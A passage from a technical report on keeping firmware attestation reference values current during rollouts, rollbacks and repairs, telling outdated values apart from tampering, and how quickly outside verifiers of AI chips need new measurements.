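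### A timeline for one release

Suppose an operator has 10,000 identical servers on firmware release 1.3, and release 1.4 fixes a security flaw. After a one-week trial, the rollout takes 60 days.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Servers on 1.4 | Releases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The build system computes the hash of 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 12 January | The operator signs and publishes it | 0 | 1.3 |
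| 13 January | Every verifier confirms that it has the new value | 0 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 14 January | The trial group installs 1.4 | 100 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 21 January | The wider rollout starts, at 165 servers a day | 100 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 22 March | The last server in service installs 1.4 | 10,000 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 5 April | The operator withdraws 1.3 | 10,000 | 1.4 |

The verifier accepts both the old and new reference values for 82 days. The last two weeks give the operator time to deal with machines that have not yet updated and to reconsider the release.

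During the overlap, the verifier would not detect an attacker rolling an updated server back to 1.3. A rough measure of this exposure is the number of updated servers multiplied by the number of days 1.3 stays on the list.

The trial week contributes 100 × 7 = 700 server-days. Over the 60-day rollout the number of updated servers rises from 100 to 10,000, so the average is 5,050 and the exposure is 303,000. The final two weeks add 10,000 × 14 = 140,000, for a total of 443,700. Other withdrawal dates give these results:

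| Date 1.3 leaves the list | Exposure in server-days | Servers still waiting, which would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | 88,380 | 4,620 |
| 22 March | 303,700 | 0, apart from any in repair |
| 5 April | 443,700 | 0 |
| 31 December | 3,143,700 | 0 |

If r is the daily chance that an attacker rolls a given updated server back to 1.3, the expected number of attacks during the overlap is r times the exposure. If r is one in a million, the expected number is 0.4 by 5 April and 3.1 by the end of December. Attackers choose when to act, so these figures are better for comparing overlaps than for predicting attacks. The withdrawal date also limits how long an attack can stay hidden, because a server still on 1.3 will fail its first check after 5 April. If the hardware refuses to load firmware with a lower security version number (SVN), r may be close to zero and a long overlap adds little risk.

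Several overlaps can run at once, as with Meta's maintenance trains. A maker's overlap can also last long enough for other security updates to arrive before it ends. According to Intel's dates, four levels were available for TDX machines on 1 March 2026, levels 18 through 21, and level 18 was still the default.

### Google's policy for each machine

A list shared by the whole fleet has to accept 1.3 on every server until the last one has updated. A verifier could instead accept 1.3 only on the servers that are still supposed to run it. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (May 2024) describes a system that works this way, though Google warns that its systems may have changed since.

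The system is older than that document. Jeff Andersen presented it at a firmware conference in *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* (2021), which lists large-scale recovery from firmware vulnerabilities among the system's main goals.

Google gives every machine its own signed policy. For each security chip in the machine, the policy contains:

- the root certificate that validates the chip's signatures;
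- the chip's unique hardware identity;
- the firmware that the chip itself should be running;
- the measurement expected at each boot stage;
- the chip's name and its physical location in the machine, which the repair systems use.

Google's central management software, the control plane, records each machine's hardware and the software it should run. When either changes, the control plane generates a new policy, signs it and stores it on the machine. The verifier is the job scheduler, which has to stay available even when other services are down. It can fetch the policy from the machine it is checking, so it doesn't depend on a central database.

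A machine that stores its own policy could present an old one. To prevent this, Google gives each policy a unique revocation serial number and revokes the old policy when the machine's intended hardware or software changes. Google sends revocation lists to the verifiers in advance, through the same system it uses for other credentials, and can push them quickly in an emergency. The public keys for checking policies come with the verifiers' operating system image, so Google can't start using a new signing key until the verifiers' machines have an image that contains the matching public key.

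Google runs the check at set points in a machine's life, including just before it schedules work there:

1. The scheduler fetches the policy and checks it against its local keys and revocation list.
2. It sends a fresh random number to each security chip and collects the signed measurements. The board controller carries these messages, but the scheduler doesn't need to trust it, because the chips sign the replies.
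3. It compares the chips' identities, their firmware and their measurements with the policy.
4. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials for the job. If not, the machine gets no customer jobs, and an alert goes to the repair system, which tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically.

When failures rise during a rollout, Google's system stops the rollout automatically and alerts engineers, since most attestation failures come from bugs in rollouts. If reinstalling the software doesn't fix the machines, Google rolls the release back or rolls out a corrected one.

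Google doesn't publish the failure rate that triggers a stop, but an operator can set a threshold based on its own normal failure rate. If one check in 1,000 usually fails, the chance of three or more unrelated failures in a trial group of 100 is less than one in 6,000, so three failures would be a sensible point to stop.

In the example above, giving each machine its own policy would reduce the exposure from 443,700 server-days to 10,000, assuming each old policy is revoked once the server has installed 1.4 and the revocation takes a day to reach the verifiers. But the operator would have to sign 10,000 new policies and revoke 10,000 old ones for a single release, while a shared list needs one addition and one removal.

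A server that has its new policy but not yet its new firmware will fail attestation, so the operator should make both changes while the server is out of service.

An outside verifier could not simply adopt these policies, because they record what the operator intends each machine to run, and an operator could intend to run something the verifier would reject.

### Going back to an old release

Suppose the operator discovers on 12 April that release 1.4 makes servers hang. The reference value for 1.3 came off the list a week earlier, so any server rolled back to 1.3 will fail attestation. The operator has to restore that value at every verifier before rolling back the first server, just as it would add the value for a new release before installing it.

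Restoring the value for 1.3 is simple if the operator removed it with a rule in its own policy. It is harder if the maker has permanently revoked the certificate behind the manifest, because the maker then has to sign the values again. NVIDIA treats a revoked driver or GPU firmware release as unusable and tells users to switch to a version it hasn't revoked.

Restoring 1.3 also brings back its security flaw. A new release that keeps the security fix and removes the fault is safer, if the servers can wait for it. Otherwise the operator could accept 1.3 again, but only on named servers and only until a fixed date.

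Some faults appear late, like the one that made GPUs hang only after more than 60 days of continuous running. In the timeline, the trial servers reach 60 days on 15 March, three weeks before the operator removes 1.3 from the list. If the operator had removed it on 1 March, rollback to 1.3 would no longer have been possible by the time the fault could appear.

The hardware or its maker may rule out rolling back to earlier firmware. For customers using its confidential-computing features, NVIDIA does not support downgrading its HGX Hopper firmware, which serves H100-generation systems, from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. When rollback is ruled out, keeping the old reference measurement helps only servers that have not yet updated, so the operator should run a longer trial before the main rollout.

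### Emergency patches

In an emergency the operator can cut the trial to hours and the rollout to days, but the verifiers still need the new reference value before servers receive the fix. Otherwise the first servers to receive it will fail attestation.

The period when both old and new measurements are accepted can't always be short, because servers can't update until vendors release the new firmware. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six common vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX and found that device vendors took almost two months to release the boot firmware updates. Some products had the fix before the flaw became public, while others got it after several months or never.

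Intel's attestation service applies each new security level immediately, so Intel's *Platform TCB* offers a sample policy that accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months. The seven months run from the date of the machine's old level, so the real grace period after a new level comes out can be much shorter. A TDX machine at the level of 12 August 2025 would pass until 12 March 2026, only 30 days after the next level came out. A misleading comment in the sample says a machine must be both up to date and within the seven months, but the code accepts a machine that meets either condition.

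A machine can also have a fix before attestation can confirm it. Intel released microcode for one flaw in its Xeon 6 processors while the matching attestation update was still planned. AMD required new microcode for a flaw that could defeat the protection of confidential virtual machines, and some machines needed new security-processor firmware to support attestation. A customer's virtual machine could verify the fix only after the host had updated its boot firmware and rebooted. If the verifier's owner raises the minimum version before attestation can confirm the fix, servers that already have it will fail.

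Fixes can also reach servers before the flaw is public. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (Flashbots, 2026) reports that Flashbots had patched all its affected systems before Intel disclosed two TDX vulnerabilities. A verifier that matches exact hashes and relies on public manifests would raise a false alarm about servers patched this early. The maker can avoid this by sending verifiers the new hash in advance, which reveals that a release exists but not what it fixes.

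### Replaced parts

Under Google's system, a replacement network card fails the old policy even if it is genuine and has the right firmware, because its hardware identity is different. The repair process has to update the record in the control plane, which then produces a new policy. If a technician swaps the card without recording it, the machine stays out of service. A shared list that covers every card of one model avoids this false alarm, but it misses an unauthorised swap for another genuine card.

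A spare part can also bring back old firmware. A card that has been on a shelf since January may still have release 1.3 when a technician installs it in May, a month after the operator withdrew that release's reference value. The operator should update spares before they go into a server, or at least before the server's next check. Even a repair that uses no new parts can change a measurement, as with NVIDIA's method of switching off a faulty memory channel in some H100-generation GPUs.

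### Updates without a reboot

Some components can now update their firmware while a server runs, so a verifier that checks only boot measurements might miss changes made since the last restart. CoRIM (Birkholz et al.) defines a flag for these components, *is-runtime-updatable*. The flag means only that the component supports such updates, not that one has happened or is due. A verifier can use it to decide which machines to check again without waiting for a restart.

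The new code may start working before it shows up in the evidence. Intel therefore classifies each security fix by what a machine must do to prove that it has it:

| Kind of fix | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Nothing further if the host software supports live updates, otherwise restart |
| SGX microcode that the operating system can load | Stop all enclaves, run a special instruction and start them again |
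| Microcode that must come with the boot firmware | Install new boot firmware |
| Authenticated code module, which is part of the boot firmware | Install new boot firmware and do a full power cycle |

If an operator plans a live update for a fix in the last two rows, its servers will keep reporting the old level and will fail attestation once the verifier stops accepting that level.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lets the host replace the security processor's firmware while virtual machines run, but the new version is provisional until the host commits it. In AMD's example, a host running version 1.51.1 installs 1.51.21. It can then commit the new version or go back to 1.51.1, and the firmware rejects any other change. Until the host commits, the security version tied to its signing key cannot exceed that of the old firmware. A verifier that already requires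 the higher security version will therefore reject the server, even though the server is running the fix. The operator should commit the new firmware across the fleet before the verifier's owner raises the minimum security version.

An update on these processors can also make the signature check fail, before the verifier compares any measurements. AMD derives the signing key from secrets in the chip and the security version numbers of its firmware, so a higher number produces a new key with a new certificate. AMD lets the host keep reporting the old number, and signing with the old key, until customers have fetched the new certificate. Committing the firmware resets the reported number to the current one, so the operator has to make sure customers have the new certificate before committing, or set the old number again afterwards.

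In April 2026, Tycho Andersen of AMD proposed Linux support for these live updates in the patch *crypto/ccp: Implement SNP firmware live update*. The patch handles a bug that makes successful updates across version 1.58.03 appear to time out. A rollout tool without a similar check would record the update as failed and expect the old firmware's values, even though the server is already running the new firmware. An update that does fail can leave the security processor unusable until an administrator reloads the old firmware. Linux doesn't keep a copy, so the operator needs to save the old image as well as its reference value.

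### Pre-release drivers

Operators may want to test a GPU driver before its general release. NVIDIA publishes manifests for some pre-release drivers and marks them with a *certificate hold*, a revocation status that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's attestation service used to pass these drivers, but since version 3.3, dated 5 December 2024, it fails them by default. A test group on a pre-release driver could have started failing attestation that day with no change to its servers.

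A customer can still accept a pre-release driver by adding a header to each request to the service. NVIDIA's local verifier, which the customer runs itself, has an equivalent option, `--allow_hold_cert`. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also describes a warning field in the results, which the service fills in when a certificate is on hold.

Neither the header nor the option specifies a particular driver. If an operator turns either one on for the whole fleet, any server could pass with any pre-release driver whose manifest is on hold. It is safer to allow holds only for the test group and to require a specific driver version there. If NVIDIA changes the driver at all before the final release, the measurements may change too, and the operator has to start again from the first step.

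## Telling an outdated reference value from tampering

Even a careful rollout produces some failures, and someone has to work out whether each server failed because of a gap in the verifier's list or because of an intruder. Google acknowledges that a failure can be malicious but attributes most of its own to bugs in software rollouts, without giving figures.

A rollout bug can make a server fail verification even when the reference values are current. If the policy specifies a release for each machine, a server that should have release 1.4 fails when the deployment tool leaves it on 1.3, and installing 1.4 helps. If the tool installs 1.4 before the verifier has its hash, the reference value is outdated, so reinstalling the software doesn't help.

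### Updates that nobody told the verifier about

Operating systems cause many of these failures because they have so many files. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a machine enters a failed state if even one measured file isn't on the list. Ozga and colleagues point out that servers may install security patches automatically, so a machine can fail attestation before anyone has looked at the patch.

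Ruffin and colleagues studied this experimentally in a 2025 case study of Keylime. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as showing that unexpected operating-system updates can make honest machines fail attestation, and that dynamically generated policies reduce the problem. Ruffin and colleagues also found ways for attackers to escape detection. Sasaki and colleagues give no failure counts, so their summary supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They add that the method still depends on continuous online monitoring.

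An operator can reduce the number of unexpected updates. Keylime has a tool that generates a list of hashes from a repository of RPM packages, the format that Red Hat's Linux uses. The operator could run it on a private repository before any server installs packages from there. A server that fetches a patch from a public repository would still fail attestation.

An untampered machine can fail attestation even when its list of reference values is complete. Srot's bug report, *agent fails IMA attestation when one scripts is executed quickly*, describes a fault in the Keylime software on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 that could make a machine fail when it ran one script soon after another. New reference values could not have cleared those failures. Red Hat has since fixed the fault.

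### Memory repair on Hopper GPUs

A legitimate repair can have the same effect as an update. On some GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, diagnostics that find a faulty HBM3 memory channel can program fuses in the chip to switch that channel off permanently. The GPU keeps working, so the customer doesn't have to return it. But the repair changes the physical measurements that the GPU reports, and drivers before r550.127.05 don't accept the change as valid. The check then ends in a measurement mismatch, as it might for a device that had been tampered with.

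NVIDIA lists five affected drivers: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Its notice's title gives the range as r550.0 to r550.90.12, which leaves out 550.113. An operator who relied on the title could mistake a repaired GPU on that driver for a compromised one.

In this case a software update fixes the failure instead of causing it. If 5,000 GPUs run driver 550.90.07 and 40 of them have had a channel switched off, those 40 can fail while the other 4,960 pass, even though all of them have the same driver and firmware. This would look like targeted tampering to someone without the repair records.

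NVIDIA states that these failures are not a security vulnerability and suggests referring security teams to its notice. However, the notice shows only that repaired GPUs can fail with those drivers, not that a particular GPU has been repaired, and an intruder could use the same explanation to conceal tampering. The operator should look for the GPU's serial number in the repair records and then install r550.127.05 or later. If the GPU still fails, it has a different problem.

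### Sorting a GPU failure by its result fields

In *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters (2025) list clear results and methods for handling system updates among the things remote attestation needs to become practical. NVIDIA's attestation results for GPUs are already fairly detailed. Version 3.0 of the result format has separate fields for most steps of the check, so an operator can find the step that failed.

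The operator should save the evidence and the full result first, because resetting the GPU may remove traces of an attack. The fields then answer these questions:

| Question, in order | Likely explanation if the answer is no | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Is the GPU's report genuine, with a valid signature, a valid certificate and the right random number? | A damaged, replayed or forged report, or a problem with the GPU's certificate | Request new evidence and examine the GPU |
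| Did the verifier find manifests for the driver and the GPU firmware? | Late publication, an unsupported version or a failed connection | Look for the version in NVIDIA's catalogue over another connection |
| Are the manifests' signatures and certificates valid? | A damaged file, or an expired or revoked certificate | Read the certificate's status and any revocation reason |
| Do the manifests' versions match those the GPU reports? | The wrong file, perhaps from a stale cache | Fetch the right manifest and compare again |
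| Can the verifier read both manifests, without finding two active values for the same measurement? | A faulty manifest, or a driver and firmware that don't belong together | Try a supported pair, then report the fault to NVIDIA |
| Do the measurements match? | Wrong settings, a repair, a fault or tampering | Treat the GPU as possibly compromised |

In NVIDIA's system, a late release normally shows up as a missing manifest. The verifier looks for a manifest for the reported version, and if NVIDIA hasn't published one, the verifier has nothing to compare the measurements against.

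A mismatch against valid manifests for the right versions is more worrying, because the GPU differs from what NVIDIA specified for that release. The memory repair is one innocent explanation. NVIDIA also lists incorrect device settings, altered devices, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes. A plain list of hashes can't distinguish these cases from a late release.

A missing manifest doesn't rule out tampering with the GPU. An attacker who can make a machine report a nonexistent version, or cut the verifier's connection to the RIM Service, may cause the lookup to fail before the verifier can detect a mismatch. The server should stay out of service until the verifier has compared the measurements.

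If a certificate has been revoked and the reason is a hold, the driver may be a pre-release version. If it was revoked for any other reason, NVIDIA may have withdrawn the release. A server on a withdrawn driver can be running exactly what NVIDIA shipped, but the alarm is still correct because the verifier's owner no longer wants to accept that driver. NVIDIA recommends installing a newer version of the driver or firmware if a manifest's certificate has expired, and replacing the GPU if the GPU's own certificate has expired.

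Results in older formats are harder to interpret. In version 2.0, the field for a manifest's signature also covers the manifest's layout, its certificates, their revocation status and the version match. Other fields can rule out some of these causes, but they can't distinguish a bad signature, which suggests a damaged or forged file, from a wrong version, which may only mean a stale cache.

According to NVIDIA, version 1.0 gives customers of its remote service a list of the measurements that differ, with the value found and the value expected for each. Version 3.0 has no such fields, so an operator has to compare the saved report with the manifest to learn which measurement changed.

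When a measurement doesn't match, NVIDIA advises resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and checking again. If the failure persists, it advises the user to stop using the GPU and tell the machine's owner. This is reasonable for a customer renting a GPU from a cloud provider, but less suitable for an outside verifier, who may be inspecting that owner. A pass after the reset also shows only that the GPU matches now, so an outside verifier needs its own copy of the evidence from the first check.

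### Patterns across the fleet

Even with detailed fields, it isn't always possible to tell from a single server whether its firmware is wrong or the maker published the wrong hash. If every other server on that release fails with the same measurement, a publishing mistake becomes much more likely.

Attestation research has mostly neglected context of this kind. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026) reviewed 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 and found that comparison with a list of known-good values was still the main way to check files and firmware. Most schemes did not use the context in which a program ran, and even some that recorded its behaviour in detail judged those records against a rigid list. Some newer work uses machine learning to detect anomalies without reference values, but a model trained on the old release might well flag the new one as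 anomalous too.

Operators can compare servers only if the verifier records the measurement it found as well as whether the check passed. A failure message in enclaive's *Renew Attestation Policy After Measurement Mismatch*, a tutorial for confidential virtual machines, includes both the found and expected values. The tutorial resolves the mismatch by renewing the policy, which is safe only if the operator first establishes where the found value came from.

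Several patterns point to an innocent cause, but an attacker can imitate most of them:

| Pattern | Usual innocent cause | How an attacker could hide in it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every server on one release fails with the same measurement | A late or wrong reference value | Send one altered image to many servers through the deployment system | The maker's signed value, or a rebuild from source |
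| Unchanged servers start to fail together | An expired certificate, a stale cache or a change to the verifier | Wait for such a disruption before altering a server | A second check of the saved evidence once the verifier works again |
| Only recently repaired servers fail | A replaced part or a disabled memory channel | Alter the server during the repair | Repair records and the parts' hardware identities |
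| One server has a measurement that no other server has | An interrupted update or a rare configuration | Alter just that server and blame a failed update | Examination of that server |

An attacker who controls the deployment system can make 500 servers fail in exactly the same way, so a large group of identical failures doesn't rule out tampering. A verifier that automatically accepted any measurement shared by enough servers would accept the attacker's image. Confirmation that a new measurement is legitimate has to come from a source other than the failing servers.

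A verifier can check a new measurement of open-source software by rebuilding the software. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system for verifiable software builds that runs in a confidential virtual machine. Each release of the system is a reproducible image, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm the launch measurement before adding that measurement to a list. A verifier that doesn't want to rebuild the image can rely on a third party's signed list. For NVIDIA's proprietary GPU firmware, an outside verifier has only the signed manifest.

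If confirmation arrives late, the verifier can apply it to evidence it saved earlier. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes how to replay past checks for an audit and run "what if" checks. Suppose servers fail a check on Monday and the maker publishes the missing manifest on Thursday. The verifier can then judge Monday's evidence by the new reference values. A fresh check on Thursday is weaker, because an intruder could have restored the proper firmware in the meantime. To replay Monday's check, the verifier must also have saved the random number it sent that day.

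Google automatically reinstalls a failed machine's software, and the result can provide another clue. If many servers fail again with the same measurement after a clean installation, the reference value or the image is probably wrong. If a server passes, the fault was in its previous installation, and only the saved evidence can help distinguish a botched update from an intrusion. A lone server that keeps failing remains suspect, because malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall.

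### One tampered server among 5,001 failures

Take a fleet of 10,000 servers. Half of them install release 1.4 before the verifier has its hash, and an intruder has altered the firmware on one of the others. The verifier raises 5,001 alarms, of which one is right:

P(tampered, given an alarm) = 1 / (5,000 + 1) ≈ 0.02%.

Before the check, each server had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the altered one. For a server that fails, the chance is 1 in 5,001, which is only about double. The verifier failed the altered server, but it also failed half of the honest ones, so a failure is very weak evidence of tampering.

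Grouping the alarms by measurement helps the operator tell an outdated reference value from tampering. The 5,000 servers on release 1.4 share one hash, and the altered server has a different one. Once the operator finds the shared hash in the maker's signed manifest, that single comparison is enough to attribute all 5,000 alarms to an outdated reference value. Only the altered server's alarm remains, and it is genuine.

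A real fleet also has unrelated failures, such as network faults and software bugs. If these add ten alarms, about one for every 1,000 servers, and each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the figures are:

| | Alarms to investigate | Chance that an alarm is right | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grouping | 5,011 | 0.02% | About 2,500 hours |
| After clearing release 1.4 | 11 | 9% | 5.5 hours |

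The operator has to group servers by signed measurement rather than by version number. If altered firmware reports its version as 1.4, an operator who clears every server reporting 1.4 will also clear the altered one.

Combined hashes weaken the method. If eight components each have two live versions, the 5,000 honest servers could have up to 256 different combined hashes, an average of about 20 servers per hash. Some combinations might occur on only one server, so the altered server's hash would be one of several rare values. To identify it, the operator would need to confirm or calculate the hash of every legitimate combination.

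Operators who face 5,011 unsorted alarms will probably stop investigating them. If they check 50 at random, there is about a 1% chance that the altered server is among them. If they dismiss all the alarms as a side effect of the rollout, they will miss the altered server even though the verifier flagged it.

The habit of ignoring failures also gives attackers an opening. Suppose staff learn to ignore failures during the first three days of each driver rollout. With a new driver every 35 days, they ignore alarms on about 9% of days, and an intruder who can see a rollout begin can time an attack for those days.

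Automatic isolation avoids this neglect, but it makes false alarms much more disruptive. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* describes a 2019 test in which Keylime detected a policy violation in under a second. Within about three seconds, the other servers had dropped their encrypted connections to the offending machine. The simulated attack was a script that wasn't on the list, so a new maintenance script could have triggered the same response. If outdated values caused 5,000 failures, automatic isolation could disconnect half the fleet, and the operator might then switch it off.

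A more workable policy is to stop assigning new jobs to any server that fails, but immediately isolate only those whose measurements contradict a valid manifest or belong to no known release. If a server's manifest is missing, the operator can look for it before deciding whether to isolate the server. In the example, this policy still leaves 5,000 untampered servers without new work until the reference value arrives.

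## How soon an outside verifier of AI chips must learn new measurements

An operator that runs its own verifier can hold back a release until the verifier has the new reference value. An outside verifier cannot, because the chip's maker decides when to publish the value and the operator decides when to install the release. The outside verifier may first learn of a release when chips start failing its checks.

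### False alarms during the lag

Suppose an operator updates N chips evenly over a time T. The verifier accepts the new measurement a time L after the first chip installs the release, and L is no longer than T. The operator updates N/T chips a day, so by the time the verifier catches up, the number of wrongly flagged chips is

N × L / T.

The first of these chips waited for the whole lag and the last hardly waited at all, so the average wait was L/2. A chip that reports once every interval p sends about L/(2p) reports in that time. The number of false reports is therefore about

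(N × L / T) × L / (2p) = N × L² / (2 × T × p).

A lag twice as long flags twice as many chips and produces four times as many false reports.

If a firmware update rolls out evenly to 100,000 chips over 45 days, and the verifier learns the new measurements three days after the rollout starts, it will wrongly flag 100,000 × 3/45 = 6,667 chips. If each chip reports daily, the verifier will get 100,000 × 3²/(2 × 45 × 1) = 10,000 false alarms.

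All of these inputs are assumptions. The 45-day figure is the short end of Meta's hardware-testing cycle, and a firmware rollout could be faster or slower. Daily reports match the schedule of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service. The fleet size and the lag are just round numbers.

The figure of 6,667 includes every chip running the unlisted release. If daily reports are spread evenly around the clock, about 1,111 recently updated chips avoid failing because the new value arrives before their next report, which leaves 5,556 that fail. If the verifier also checks each chip as it returns from the update, none avoid failing, and the number of false reports rises to 16,667.

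A driver with ten releases a year would produce about 100,000 false reports annually, counting only daily reports. That is less than 0.3% of the 36.5 million reports the fleet sends each year, but an outside verifier may have to treat each false report as a possible violation.

### The deadline

If the verifier's owner will tolerate a fraction f of the chips being flagged, the lag can be at most f × T, where T is the length of the rollout. If f is 0.1%, the limit is about 65 minutes for a 45-day rollout and about 3 minutes for an emergency patch that reaches the whole fleet in two days.

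The deadline is looser if the owner counts only chips that fail a daily report. When the lag L is shorter than the reporting interval, each chip sends at most one false report, so the fraction that fails is L²/(2 × T × p). Setting this fraction equal to f and solving for L gives √(2 × f × T × p).

| Rollout | Longest lag if every updated chip counts | Longest lag if only failed daily reports count |
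|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 65 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| 2 days | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours |

The stricter column applies if a chip must pass a check before it returns to service, as in Google's system. The looser column suits a verifier that only collects daily reports, but that verifier may take a day to detect a tampered chip.

Real rollouts are rarely even, and most start with a trial group. If the operator starts with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, 1% of the fleet is immediately on an unlisted release, which is ten times the tolerance. A trial of 100 chips stays at the 0.1% tolerance however long it lasts. If that trial runs for a week, the maker and the verifier have a week to fix a missing value, provided the operator doesn't widen the rollout until the verifier confirms it has the value.

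### One failure in a large cluster

A tolerance of 0.1% can still be too loose for a training job that needs all of its hosts. Meta notes that any component failure can interrupt or halt synchronous training, in which thousands of chips work in step. A failed check would have the same effect if the policy were to remove the failing host from the job.

If a fraction f of hosts mismatch at random, the chance that a cluster of n hosts has at least one mismatch is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the chance below 1%, f must fall to about 0.001%. This would limit the lag to 39 seconds in the 45-day rollout and less than 2 seconds in the two-day one.

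The calculation assumes that mismatched hosts are scattered at random. Grouping them would limit failures to fewer clusters. With eight chips to a host, 100,000 chips make 12,500 hosts, or about a dozen clusters of 1,000 hosts each. A 0.1% mismatch rate would mean 12 or 13 mismatched hosts. If the operator picks them all from one cluster, only that cluster has failures.

Larger units of attestation have the opposite effect. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a rack as one trusted system. If the whole rack gets a single verdict, one missing reference value for a switch could make 72 GPUs fail attestation.

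A verifier that polls hourly can't reliably meet a deadline of minutes or seconds, so it has to receive the new reference measurements before the first chip installs the release. Supplying them that early should be technically easy for a maker such as NVIDIA, whose builds already produce them.

A day's notice is probably enough for a routine release. That leaves time for hourly polling, a stale cache and one failed attempt, though an independent firmware review would need longer. For an emergency patch, the maker should send the new measurement directly to the verifier, and the operator should start the rollout as soon as the verifier acknowledges it. This is safer than relying on a fixed notice period, because a missing acknowledgement alerts the operator that the measurement may not have arrived.

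### Provisional verdicts

When advance notice fails, the verifier could return "provisional" instead of "fail" for an unknown measurement and give the maker a fixed time to supply the reference value. The verdict would become a pass if the value arrives in time and a fail if it doesn't. A three-day limit would be just long enough to cover the lag in the example, and all 6,667 chips could keep working.

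Only a missing manifest should lead to a provisional verdict, not a measurement mismatch, and NVIDIA already reports the two as separate errors.

A dishonest operator could use the three days to run unlisted software on every chip at once. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations in that time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk at that amount of training compute.

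The verifier could cap provisional verdicts at 6,667 chips at a time, since an honest rollout in the example never has more than that waiting. The operator would then get at most 20,000 chip-days instead of 300,000.

The time limit also has to apply to each chip rather than to each hash. If it restarts with every new hash, the operator can change one byte every three days and never fail. Even a limit of ten provisional periods a year for each chip, one for each driver release, would leave the chip unverified for 30 days, or 8% of the year.

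Provisional verdicts are safer for GPU firmware than for host software. An H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so unless the operator can defeat that check or get NVIDIA's help, it can run only genuine releases while a verdict is provisional. Requiring a minimum version would exclude old, flawed releases. On the host, an operator that controls the signing keys can run any software it chooses.

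Other proposals allow similar delays. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if a chip needs a new licence every three months, its operator can ignore an update for that long. Shorter licences reduce this delay but create more work for operators.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, would also allow some time. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House of Representatives, would let the final rule require reports of chips whose mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted them. The rule would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. An update that broke the check would presumably qualify for this time, but the amendment lets the Commerce Department decide how long it is.

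*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a graded response to ambiguous findings. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. For an unknown hash, the verifier would start by asking the maker whether it belongs to a genuine release. This approach spares an honest operator an immediate shutdown, but each step also gives a dishonest operator more time.

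### Judging saved evidence later

The verifier in the example could clear all 10,000 false reports on the fourth day by replaying saved evidence once the missing value arrives. Saving the evidence takes little storage, since the whole fleet produces about 1 gigabyte a day if each report takes 10 kilobytes.

If the verifier delays its verdict, it must still decide whether the chips may work in the meantime. If it stops them, an honest operator loses the work, but if it lets them run, a dishonest operator can finish a forbidden job before anyone objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so some violations can't be undone.

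An operator that wants to avoid detection can still be deterred if it expects a later verdict. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes re-reading old usage logs with improved methods of classifying workloads, so that an operator can't be sure a deception will stay hidden. The outcome is more predictable with exact hashes, because the operator eventually fails verification if the measurement is truthful and no maker ever vouches for it.

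This does not work if the maker cooperates with the operator. A maker could sign a manifest on Thursday for a special release that one customer ran on Monday, and the later check would pass. To prevent this, the verifier could refuse to clear old evidence unless the maker had committed to the release's hash before deployment, for example in a public log. An honest maker that was late would fail the same test, so the verifier might accept late manifests, but only after an explanation.

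The operator might also withhold evidence that it expects to fail verification, so the verifier has to count a missing report as a failure and keep its own list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Values that the machine carries

If the machine sends the maker's signed manifest with its evidence, the verifier gets the new measurements without any lag, even for a release it has not seen before.

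As with Google's launch endorsements, a dishonest operator can still pick an old, flawed release, or could present one that the maker produced specially for it. Accepting carried values is therefore about as permissive as a signature rule, so the verifier also needs a public log and either a version floor or a withdrawal list.

The result is much worse if the operator signs the manifest, because the operator could then run any software and supply a matching reference value. The check would prove only that the machine runs the software the operator claims.

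| Approach | Benefit to an honest operator | What a dishonest operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No false alarms from a late value | Nothing extra, unless the maker helps |
| Provisional verdict | Chips keep working during the lag | Run unlisted software until the limit |
| Later verdict, with chips running meanwhile | The record is corrected afterwards | Finish a job before the verdict |
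| Value signed by the maker and carried by the machine | No lag | Choose any signed release that the verifier hasn't excluded |
| Value signed by the operator and carried by the machine | No lag | Run anything |

The first of these is the best default, and the others work better combined than alone. A verifier could give a provisional verdict only to a chip that carries a valid manifest from the maker, cap the number of such chips, and check the saved evidence against the public log a few days later. A missing log entry would then not harm an honest operator if the maker added it in time.

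### Private firmware and unreleased versions

Makers' catalogues don't cover everything in an AI server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Amazon is replacing the network cards in its NVL72 racks with cards from a different manufacturer, and NVIDIA's catalogue wouldn't contain values for those. Large operators may also write their own host software and regard it as a trade secret. An outside verifier then has to rely on the operator it is checking to supply the reference value.

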